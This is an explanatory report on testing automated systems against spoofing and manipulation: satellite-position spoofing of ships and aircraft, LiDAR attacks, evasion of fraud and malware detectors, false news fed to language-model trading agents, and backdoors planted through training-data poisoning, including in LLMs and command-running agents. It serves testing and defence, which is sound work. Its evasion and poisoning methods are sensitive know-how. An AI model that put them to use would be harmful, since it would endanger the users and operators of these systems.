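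A fault on a single ship can produce the same record, so the second stage looked for several ships with matching errors in the same area at the same time. A transmitter that covers a region affects every ship in it, regardless of flag. The typical cluster contained ships from 30 flag states, which makes coordinated deception by their owners unlikely.

The study found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the fleet it examined, and 31 zones where episodes recurred. Raymaker and colleagues judge the evidence of spoofing to be strong in 22 zones, of which 13 match outside reports and 9 were previously undocumented. They rejected ordinary jamming because it produces gaps, whereas these ships reported coherent false tracks such as circles and straight lines. Across 22 busy ports with no known spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships.

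The nine new zones deserve more caution than the thirteen. Two of them, both in the North Sea and Baltic group, show irregular tracks, which the study calls the hardest to tell from harmless faults. The number of affected ships also depends heavily on the criterion. In the Gulf of Mexico, it was 13 under the strict rule and 1,196 if one implausible report was enough to count a ship as affected.

In January 2025, the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other ships in the Red Sea appeared to jump onto a straight line near Port Sudan. The latitude of this false track matched that of the one MSC Antonia reported in May to five decimal places, or about one metre. The same source probably caused both, and anyone who had monitored the area could have warned MSC Antonia's crew.

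These figures are a lower bound. The method can't detect errors under 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour or an attack on one ship, so it would miss nearly every careful takeover. The figures show how common cruder attacks are. A company with many vehicles could also easily compare position errors across them. An error shared by unrelated vehicles in one area suggests interference, while an error confined to one vehicle suggests a fault or a targeted attack. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a public tool that maps possible spoofing from the same kind of ship broadcasts, though its developers call it a small informal project.

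Interference also occurs far from war zones. On 29 January 2026, ships approaching Long Beach in California reported losing satellite positioning, and at least seven showed sudden jumps in reported position. Inside GNSS's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026) places the event within a period of GPS tests. The cause may therefore not have been hostile, but a navigation system has to handle false signals whatever their source.

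### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) publishes a running list of the flight information regions (blocks into which states divide airspace for traffic services) most affected by jamming and spoofing. The list had 43 regions in the seven days to 25 November 2026, including Ankara, Warsaw and Bangkok, and 49 over 30 days. EASA marked spoofing in 6 of the 43 and 10 of the 49. It builds the list mainly from the position quality that aircraft broadcast, which drops when signals are jammed, and looks for physically impossible speeds as a sign of spoofing.

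Other counts use different units and do not add up to one total:

- EASA recorded about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article. The same summary includes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times as common as the reports suggest, which would mean about 300,000 events.
- Sweden and five neighbouring states told the UN's aviation body that interference from Russia had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region.
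- The airline association IATA found 193% more interference in 2025 than in 2023, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports.

The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) campaigns for alternatives to GPS and has an interest in showing that the problem is large, but official figures also indicate that it is. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

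The most dangerous effect EASA describes starts with a false terrain warning. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a false position makes a distant mountain appear close, the system warns the pilots to pull up. Some crews have then climbed steeply without first coordinating with air traffic control, which could bring them close to other aircraft. Ignoring the alarm is also risky because it may be genuine. EASA's remedies rely heavily on crew training, prompt reports and ground-based radio beacons that work without satellites. The July 2026 revision of EASA's safety bulletin added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference.

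### Stolen cargo

News reports in October 2026 described a wave of thefts of data-centre equipment from American trucks. Thieves had taken more than $100 million of goods since June, according to an Ars Technica article that RNTF reposted as *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports a single theft of $38 million in Reno.

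The thieves relied mostly on account fraud. They took over freight brokers' accounts, posted fake shipments and sent malicious links to trucking firms that replied. They then used those firms' accounts to bid for real loads, and sometimes hired drivers who didn't know about the scheme. In one of the largest thefts, false tracking coordinates kept anyone from following the load.

The reports don't establish whether the thieves produced those coordinates by sending a false radio signal to the tracker or by changing the data after it left the truck. Authenticated satellite signals would stop the first method but not the second. RNTF's *GPS spoofing helps in $1,000,000 theft of celebrity tequila* (2024) describes an earlier cargo theft that used false signals, and cites a Mexican government figure that thieves used GPS jammers in 85% of the country's cargo thefts.

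### Software or people

Someone protecting an automated system needs to know in which of these cases a machine acted on the false measurement without a person in between.

| Case | False measurement | What acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware test vehicle | LiDAR points removed or added | The driving software, which hit the mock car or stopped for a phantom wall |
| Texas drone | Satellite position | The drone's flight control, which made it drop |
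| Airliners | Satellite position | An automatic terrain alarm, then the pilots |
| MSC Antonia | Satellite position | The crew |
| Data-centre cargo | Tracking coordinates | Remote monitoring, by staff or software |

The two clearest cases of a wrong automatic decision were both research demonstrations. In the large field incidents, false signals misled people directly or caused errors in an instrument whose output people then followed. This is partly because crews make the final decisions on ships and airliners. It offers little reassurance to makers of driverless vehicles, which would receive the same false signals and have no crew to question them.

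### Signals that prove their origin

The direct way to protect a sensor that accepts any well-formed signal is to use signals that an attacker can't produce in time. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, provides such signals in its open service through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. The European Union declared it operational in July 2025, and as of 2026 anyone with a suitable receiver can use it for free.

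Each satellite's data comes with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The system publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point carries a digital signature, then recomputes the tag. A forger does not have the key until it is published, and by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages that use it. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct time from another source. If an attacker can set the receiver's clock back far enough, it will accept messages forged with keys that are already public.

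Authentication of this kind verifies a message's content but not when it left the satellite, and a receiver computes its position from arrival times. An attacker can record genuine signals and play them back with their authentication tags still valid. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the delay goes into the clock error b in the equation for ρᵢ, and the receiver reports the position of the antenna that made the recording. If the attacker can separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount, they can move the reported position wherever they want. One extra microsecond of delay on a single satellite's signal adds about 300 metres to its measured distance.

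A good receiver clock limits replay, because the delay makes satellite time fall behind the receiver's own. A cheap clock helps little, because with an uncorrected error of one part in a million it drifts by 60 microseconds a minute, equivalent to 18 kilometres of range. Replay is also easier against a receiver that has just started up than against one that has tracked the true signals for an hour and will detect the change.

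GPS does not offer civil users an equivalent authentication service in normal operation. Many receivers combine GPS with Galileo, so a product may authenticate signals from some satellites and accept the rest without authentication. The buyer should ask what the product does when the two groups conflict, because a receiver that averages them gains little from authentication.

LiDAR fingerprinting applies the same idea to light, but its code is so short that an attacker who floods the sensor with pulses fast enough can match it by chance. A code this short is therefore better at stopping phantom objects, which need many consistent points, than at stopping an attacker who only wants to destroy measurements.

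Active sensors such as LiDAR and radar can also use challenge and response, in which the sensor skips pulses at random and keeps listening. A skipped pulse has no true echo, so anything the sensor receives in that interval is interference. Sato and colleagues' phantom wall contained over 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. If the LiDAR had skipped a random 1% of its pulses, an attacker who predicted the pulse times would have sent about ten false echoes during the skipped pulses. The LiDAR would also have lost 1% of its real points. An attacker who waits for each pulse avoids this check but, as explained above, cannot place a phantom closer than the attacking device. Light from other cars' LiDARs will sometimes arrive during skipped pulses too, so the alarm needs a threshold based on recordings from real traffic.

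This test does not work for a satellite receiver, which sends no pulse that it could withhold. No form of authentication stops jamming, either. Authentication replaces a false position with a missing one, so the system must have a safe response to losing its position.

### What to demand of a supplier

EASA asks aircraft and equipment makers to assess the combined effects of jamming and spoofing on their products and to tell operators how to detect and handle them. Buyers of other systems can require the same in their contracts. Suppliers should include test results for the exact model and software version they are selling.

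1. For LiDAR, ask whether the sensor randomises its timing, whether it marks its pulses and how much timing error it tolerates. Ask for results under flooding, with the width of the area in which objects disappeared. The supplier should also state whether the sensor reports that it is under attack or simply delivers fewer points.
2. For radar, ask whether the sweeps vary unpredictably and what the unit reports when it receives a signal during a silent period.
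3. For motion sensors, ask for results from the finished, mounted product, because the case changes how sound reaches the chip. The supplier should also state how long the system can navigate without satellites before its position error exceeds an agreed limit.
4. For satellite receivers, ask which signals the product authenticates, what happens when a check fails and where the receiver gets its time. It should report a missing position and a suspect position as different faults.
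5. Ask how the receiver recovers. EASA lists cases in which the receiver did not regain GPS within a reasonable time after the aircraft left the affected area. A draft receiver standard, expected to go through open consultation in 2026 or 2027, would require recovery once interference ends. A buyer need not wait for it.

Antennas that suppress signals from suspicious directions can help against jamming and spoofing. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that a standards group has only started to evaluate options for civil aircraft, so a supplier who offers such an antenna today should explain how it was qualified. The buyer should also ask for stored raw measurements, because a log of final positions may not show whether a jump in position came from the receiver, the tracking service or someone with a stolen password.

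### Tests in a shielded room

Radio tests raise a legal issue that the camera tests do not, because a false satellite signal can reach a passing aircraft or an ambulance, whereas a sticker on a private track affects nobody else. The United States and European countries forbid unauthorised transmissions on satellite navigation frequencies, even where owning the equipment is legal. RNTF notes that owning a GPS jammer is legal in the United States, whereas Mexican law provides for 12 to 15 years in prison for people who carry or use one.

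The safest method is to connect a signal simulator to the receiver's antenna socket by cable, so that almost no signal leaves the equipment. If the test has to include the antenna, a shielded room keeps the signals inside. The tester should ask the national radio regulator in writing whether such a test needs a licence. Before any test with false signals, the tester should also measure the leakage outside the room with the door closed. An open-air test needs explicit authorisation, even in a private field.

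Testers can study most questions about a receiver in a shielded room. They can simulate a journey, then add jamming, a sudden jump, a slow drift and a replay of recorded signals, with an undisturbed journey as the control. Each run should record the time until the first alarm, the largest position error before that alarm and the time to recover afterwards. If a false drift moves the position by half a metre per second, a receiver that raises the alarm after one minute will already have an error of 30 metres, which is tolerable for a ship in open water but not for a car.

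These measurements describe only the receiver. To learn whether a drone would drop or a car would change lanes, the tester should connect the receiver to the product's real computer and use a simulator to supply the other sensor data. The planning software then acts on the false position without moving a vehicle. If a radar unit fits in the room, a target simulator can test it there in the same way. Testing motion sensors requires a sound-insulated box and hearing protection for the tester instead of radio shielding.

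LiDAR tests use invisible laser light rather than radio frequencies, and that light can injure eyes and damage cameras. The tests need a laser safety officer and a closed indoor range, followed by a closed road if the buyer needs results at driving speed. Indoor tests can show whether a LiDAR rejects false pulses, but they can't reproduce the difficulty of hitting a small sensor on a car 100 metres away. An attack that has worked only indoors should therefore be tried again in the road test.

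## Testing systems that decide from records and data feeds

Fraud models, malware filters and trading programs read records, which are lists of fields with different meanings. An attacker can brighten every pixel of an image by one small step, but changing a phone type from Android to iPhone, or an account's opening date from yesterday to 2015, is not a comparably small step. Each field has rules about its possible values, and some fields are harder to change than others. Attackers change only the easy ones, so a tester has to find out how much money or effort each change takes.

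### Pricing the fields

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure attacks in money instead of distance. They define the utility of an attack as

u = g − c,

where g is what the attacker gains if it works and c is the cost of altering the record. The attacker goes ahead only if u exceeds some minimum profit. Raising a fraudulent payment from $200 to $2,000, for example, increases the gain if the detector lets it through. The defender does not need exact costs. A lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands anyone who has to pay more.

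To apply this, a tester lists for each field who controls it, how much money or effort it takes to change, and how much a change affects the score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a card check adds points for each of five warning signs and refuses any payment that scores 60 or more. A thief's €400 purchase shows all five signs and scores 100.

| Warning sign | Who controls the field | Cost of removing the sign | Points | Points after dropping the device sign |
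|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual type of device | The payer | €1 | 25 | – |
| Location far from the cardholder's home | Mostly the payer | €4 | 20 | 25 |
| Large amount | The payer | €80 in lost takings | 15 | 20 |
| New account with the shop | The shop, though old accounts are for sale | €30 | 25 | 35 |
| No online purchases last year | The bank | Impossible | 15 | 20 |

If s is the current score, L is the limit and changing field i costs cᵢ and removes pᵢ points, the thief looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost for which

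s − (sum of the pᵢ) < L.

The thief has to remove more than 40 points. Changing the device and the location removes 45 and costs €5.

The device sign is the cheapest for an attacker to remove, so the bank drops it and retrains the model, which spreads its 25 points over the other four signs. The cheapest way to get the purchase past the model is now to use a false location and an old shop account, which costs €34. If the bank had deleted the device sign without retraining, and kept the other points and the limit the same, the purchase would have scored 75, and a false location costing €4 would have been enough.

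The new model is also less accurate. A fraud with an unusual device, a distant location and no online purchases last year used to score 60 and now scores 45, so the bank lets it through. If 10 of every 100 past frauds fitted that pattern, the model would miss 10 more of every 100 frauds. A genuine customer who makes a large purchase on holiday after a year without online shopping used to score 50 and now scores 65, so the bank refuses the payment.

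An extra €29 will not stop a thief who clears €150 on a purchase, but it removes the profit from a purchase that clears €30. If the thief can use the same old shop account for ten payments, the account costs €3 per payment and each attack costs €7 in total. Limiting how often an account can be reused may therefore help the bank more than giving more weight to the account's age. Thieves are also short of time, since, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, fraudsters have a limited number of cards and need to quickly find a pattern that works.

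In most real models the fields interact, so the points do not simply add up. Kireev and colleagues treat each possible record as a node in a graph and each change as a step, then search for a cheap route to a record that the model accepts. They found that a defence which treats all attacks as equally important can weaken protection against attackers who value some attacks more than others. Defences that accounted for the attacker's gains worked well against both kinds of attacker.

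### Programs that must still run

A malicious program must still run and do its harm after the attacker alters it. *Tarallo* (2025) notes that many combinations of features do not correspond to any working program. Removing something the program needs is hard, but adding harmless content that never runs is usually easy.

In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased in favour of one video game. They appended a list of selected strings to malicious programs without rewriting the programs themselves. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

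The bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Three days after learning of the flaw, the company issued a patch that added checks for tampering, made the model detect features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT, which coordinates responses to software flaws, expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to find others.

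A monotonic model deals with additions more thoroughly because its suspicion score can rise but never fall when a program gains content, so appending strings does not help an attacker evade detection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that such models can be robust by design. However, the model cannot count a harmless-looking component in a program's favour.

Defenders can also look for features that attackers cannot change without disabling the attack. At a 2019 workshop described in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik presented his team's work on malicious PDF files. The team identified "conserved" features, which change if someone removes the file's malicious function. One detector had 8 of them among about 6,000 features, and another, Hidost, had 7 among about 1,000. Hidost resisted about 70%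 of attacks that altered real PDF files when the team trained it on simulated attacks that could change any feature, and 100% when the simulated attacks left the conserved features alone.

Attacks on Android malware detectors now need very little information. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used trial and error on a surrogate model to train a program to choose which code fragments from harmless apps to add to a malicious one, and when to submit the result. The real detector returned only a verdict of "malicious" or "benign". Across seven detectors and three ways of describing an app, the program got 78.8% of malicious apps past the detector within 20 queries. Choosing the fragments at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so the weakness comes largely from how easy it is to add code. Training the detectors on these attacks cut the success rate below 17%, even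 for a version of the attack with full access to the detector. The protection weakened as the attacker gained kinds of fragments that the training had not included.

These success rates assume that the altered apps still work. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked this for several attacks by running original and altered apps on a phone, operating both automatically, and comparing their calls to the Android system. All the apps altered by an earlier attack, ADE, passed the usual installation check, but only 8 of the 50 that the researchers ran behaved like the originals. Another earlier tool, which transplants code from harmless apps, at first produced 4 apps from 100 attempts against one detector, and none of the 4 ran. After two repairs, at least 32 of 50 apps behaved correctly. McFadden and colleagues took their fragments from this line of work, so their 78.8% may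 include apps that would no longer work.

Scano and colleagues' own method passed the same check in 46 of 50 cases. It also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, which runs a file through many of them. A tester should count an evasion only if the altered program still causes its intended harm. The total should also include failed searches because, as *Phantomware* (2026) points out, some malicious programs have no variant that evades detection.

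### Rewording a phishing email

A sender can change the words of an email with almost no effort. In the Proofpoint demonstration mentioned earlier, researchers built their surrogate from scores that the filter wrote into message headers, some of which came back to senders in bounce messages. Proofpoint rated the flaw low in severity in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It said that the score was only an intermediate result in a spam engine, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second engine with a separate model for each recipient. It advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and told them how to remove the scores from the headers.

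Language models can now reword a phishing message in seconds. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which such rewording substantially lowered detection by the Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint filters. The other evidence is weaker. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing written by language models is more similar to legitimate mail than older phishing is, but this similarity does not show that a filter would miss it. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports good detection, but on only 88 messages. The researchers had generated about 300 and discarded the rest as unconvincing, partly because safeguards limited what the language models would write.

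A filter can put more weight on fields that rewording does not change, for example by checking whether the logo in a message matches its sending domain. A test should therefore reword the same phishing message many times while keeping the sender and links fixed, and include reworded legitimate messages as a control.

### Loan records that have to add up

Financial records also have to obey arithmetic. For a loan of size A at monthly interest rate r over n months, the monthly instalment is

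A × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

A loan of €10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of €332. If an attack program changes the instalment to €300 and leaves the other fields alone, a simple consistency check can reject the record before the model scores it.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed in *FraudBench* how much the treatment of such rules affects test results. They used three methods, with the same limit on the size of each change, to attack neural networks that predicted loan defaults and online payment fraud. The table gives the average number of valid records for which the attack changed the model's prediction.

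| Attack method | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repair the record and change only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A lender that used the first method would wrongly conclude that its model was almost impossible to fool. The loan model relied on fields that borrowers can influence, such as amount and term. The payment model relied more on fields outside the fraudster's control, so restricting the attacker removed most of the successful attacks.

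The counts cover any changed prediction, so they may include good borrowers who the model now predicts will default, which no applicant would want. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their limit on changes does not reflect what each change would cost an attacker. Their test covers the rules and the question of control, but a lender would still have to add those costs.

They compared defences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks bad loans above good ones. Random ranking would score about 0.20, because a fifth of the loans were bad. The undefended model scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under the third method. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. Clipping extreme values to within three standard deviations of the average left the attacked model's score at 0.105, as expected, since the attack could move a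 numerical field by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The method can also change which product looks best. In a separate black-box test on online payments, the neural network was the most robust of three model types when the attack ignored the rules, but the least robust after the researchers discarded the invalid records. A buyer comparing suppliers' results should therefore ask which rules the attack had to obey.

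### False video in place of a camera

Many banks let people open an account from home by recording a live video of their face. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a photo, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, someone inserts false data between the camera and the software that analyses the image (see the diagram in *Injection attack*, Carta, 2025). According to Biometric Update, Kévin Carta, who edits the European standard for testing such attacks, says that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. The applicant owns the phone or computer, so the bank cannot assume that the video came from that device's camera.

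ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks. Tests under ISO/IEC 30107 measure the share of fakes of each type that the system accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. According to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), a page from the Swedish standards institute SIS, laboratories testing under CEN/TS 18099 also check that the system accepts legitimate users, but they do not test presentation attacks or evaluate cryptographic parts such as secure chips. A supplier whose defence depends on a camera that signs its images therefore needs a further evaluation of the signing component.

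Testers distinguish the injection method (how the false data gets in) from the injection instrument (the false data itself). Biometric Update quotes a testing specialist who recommends defences against both. A system that checks only for signs of artificial video might accept a stolen recording of the real customer, because the footage is genuine.

A pass also gives buyers little information about how many genuine customers the product turns away. The maker iProov (2026) says its system rejected 1.3% of genuine users in a CEN/TS 18099 evaluation, where the permitted maximum was 15%. For 10,000 genuine applicants, those rates would mean 130 and 1,500 rejections respectively. Buyers should ask for the measured rates as well as the certificate.

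The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests of injection attack detection in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). ISO's international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, should follow in 2027 but is still a working draft.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

In financial markets, spoofing has a separate legal meaning, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them. The exchange reports these orders correctly, but they give a false impression of how much people want to buy or sell. A trading program that uses the balance of open orders to predict prices can then make a bad trade.

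Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders for futures on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. The program kept the orders at least three or four price steps above the best asking price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that he used it on more than 400 trading days over five years (CFTC, 2015).

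The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports Sarao's admission that his program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", while only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the market. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders, which was one of several causes of the crash, and ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

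An invented example shows the effect on a trading program. Let B and S be the numbers of contracts that people are offering to buy and sell, and let the program measure the imbalance as

(B − S) / (B + S).

If B and S are both 750, the imbalance is zero. Adding 250 contracts of spoof sell orders moves it to −14%. The spoofer's main risk is that someone accepts the orders, and placing them far from the best price keeps that risk low. If the genuine orders are close to the best price and the program counts distant orders at a tenth of their size, the spoof orders move the imbalance to only −1.6%. As with the device sign in the card check, giving less weight to the feature that is easy to manipulate also loses information, here from genuine distant orders.

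Heavy fines have not ended spoofing. In September 2025 the CFTC sanctioned a Colorado trader, alleging that his spoof orders outnumbered his legitimate ones five to one (Banares, 2025, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*).

### False news for trading agents

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The hackers needed control of a trusted account, but Wang and Saxena tested whether an ordinary public post would be enough to mislead a trading agent built on a language model.

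The researchers' main agent used GPT-4o-mini to read price data and news about one of 15 US shares and choose whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one false item and counted the attack as successful if the action or the quantity changed. Without a false item, the decision did not change in any of 150 repeated runs. False information changed it 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Two stories of about 30 words, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, succeeded every time on all 15 shares.

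Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the story about the arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although this test covered only one share with five repeats. Anyone can type the name of a source into a post, so the agent was relying on a field that an attacker can easily fake. Surrounding the story with 240 other headlines did not protect the agent.

The effect also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. A tester who tries only one initial plan can therefore miss most of the danger.

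More capable models offered only partial protection. On five strong attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases and the reasoning model GPT-5 in 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. The way the test presented the false item could hide the problem completely, so a realistic test should not label the item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item that the researchers marked as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when they placed the same items first among ordinary headlines without a label.

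Splitting the work among several agents cut the attack success rate to about 9% when analyst agents reported to a central trader. The rate was still at least 74% when the agents debated one another.

These experiments measured decisions in simulation and did not include true stories as a control. An agent that sells after a true report of an arrest may be acting correctly, and one that ignores all such reports would pass the test but miss real news. A tester should therefore pair each false story with a true past story of the same kind and report how often the agent acts on each. For defences, Wang and Saxena similarly recommend measuring the attack success rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

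Testers should also try falsifying several feeds together. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an attack on the software tool an agent uses to fetch its data. The compromised tool returns false prices and matching false social media posts, so comparing the two reveals no conflict.

### Fraud, adaptation and genuine change

Some people who change a record to get a better decision are doing nothing wrong. Zeng and colleagues' loan test lets the attacker change the stated income and the amount requested. A borrower who invents an income commits fraud, but one who asks for a smaller loan is acting honestly and may be more likely to repay.

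Strategic classification is the problem of making decisions about people who know the decision rule and adapt to it. In Hardt and colleagues' 2016 model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and people then change their records if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort required.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, and applicants can easily add 20 points without becoming more likely to repay. People with scores from 580 to 599 can then qualify. The lender can raise the cutoff to 620, but then people who already had scores from 600 to 619 must also add points to get a loan they would have received anyway, and those who don't know how are refused.

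The right response depends on whether the record is true and whether the risk has really changed.

| Case | Example | Record true? | Lower risk? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Inventing a higher income | No | No | Verify the income, refuse the loan and report the fraud |
| Lawful adaptation | Repaying a credit card the day before applying and borrowing again the day after | Yes | No | Change the rule |
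| Genuine change | Repaying the card and keeping the debt low | Yes | Yes | Approve the loan |

In the second case, the lender could use the average card debt over six months instead of the balance on one day. The easiest way to lower that average is to owe less for six months, which is close to what the lender wanted.

Intent can be harder to judge. A trader who cancels an order after changing their mind is not spoofing, but the order looks the same in the data a trading program receives. Although a court can examine the trader's intentions, the program needs a rule that works for both kinds of order.

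Later repayments help a lender tell whether borrowers have become more creditworthy or have only adapted to the scoring rule. Suppose 4% of borrowers with a given score defaulted before the rule became known. If people who have recently raised their score to that level also default at about 4%, their improvement is probably real. If 8% of them default, the score has become less reliable and the lender should change the rule. It has no reason to treat those borrowers as fraudsters.

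## Checking training data and models for planted triggers

An attacker who can influence training can plant a weakness in the model instead of searching for one after it is finished. The usual method is data poisoning, or adding false or misleading items to the training data. If those items pair a trigger with an answer the attacker wants, the model can learn a backdoor.

### How a few items teach a hidden rule

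A linear classifier shows why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. Let t be 1 if a road sign has a yellow sticker on it and 0 if it does not, and let the score for "stop sign" be

s = w·x + b + u·t.

Ordinary training images have no such sticker, so t is 0 and the weight u has no effect on them. A few images of stop signs with stickers, labeled "speed limit", are therefore enough to set u. If a typical stop sign scores 6, a u of −10 makes the model misread it whenever the sticker is present. Accuracy on images without stickers stays the same, however many the tester uses.

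A neural network can learn to give a false label whenever a sticker appears, even though it has no weight set aside for the sticker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this attack by training a sign detector partly on images with a trigger and a false label. When a stop sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data.

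That average does not show that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer could have noticed the drop by comparing the model's accuracy on each class with that of an honestly trained model, but few buyers have one.

### Everyday objects as triggers

Printed triggers, like other printed attacks, work less well outdoors. *Detector Collapse* (2024) found that fixed patterns became unreliable as the viewing angle and distance changed, so its attack used a real basketball as the trigger instead. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) extended physical triggers to models that find lane markings.

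In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recommend sudden acceleration when a balloon was in view. The model did so for 92 of 100 real photos of people holding red balloons, while its score on a general benchmark fell only from 79.8% to 79.6%. In this attack, the attacker supplies the whole model.

A trigger can also be an event. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), other vehicles activate the backdoor by driving along particular paths. The attackers also trained the model not to respond to paths that almost match the trigger, which makes the trigger harder to find by accident.

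In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a model that predicts the next moments of a video for a car's planner. They altered 5% of the training clips by inserting a delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and leaving the next four unchanged. The model learned to predict that such riders would vanish. In 86.2% of test clips with the rider, it predicted an empty road and the planner chose to drive on. The planner's own training data was clean, and the poisoned clips contained no false label. The tests used recorded drives, so no car acted on the predictions.

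### What 250 documents can do

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then gibberish.

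Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Training on 100 was not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when they used a hundred times as much clean data.

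Gibberish is easy to produce and does little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues put the documents in the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to find a way to get them there, which Anthropic describes as the main obstacle.

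*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up that tested post-training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three models, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's address when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

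| Parameters | Company name in a path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it is on a single try. An average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. However, an agent that meets the trigger every day gives the attacker many attempts.

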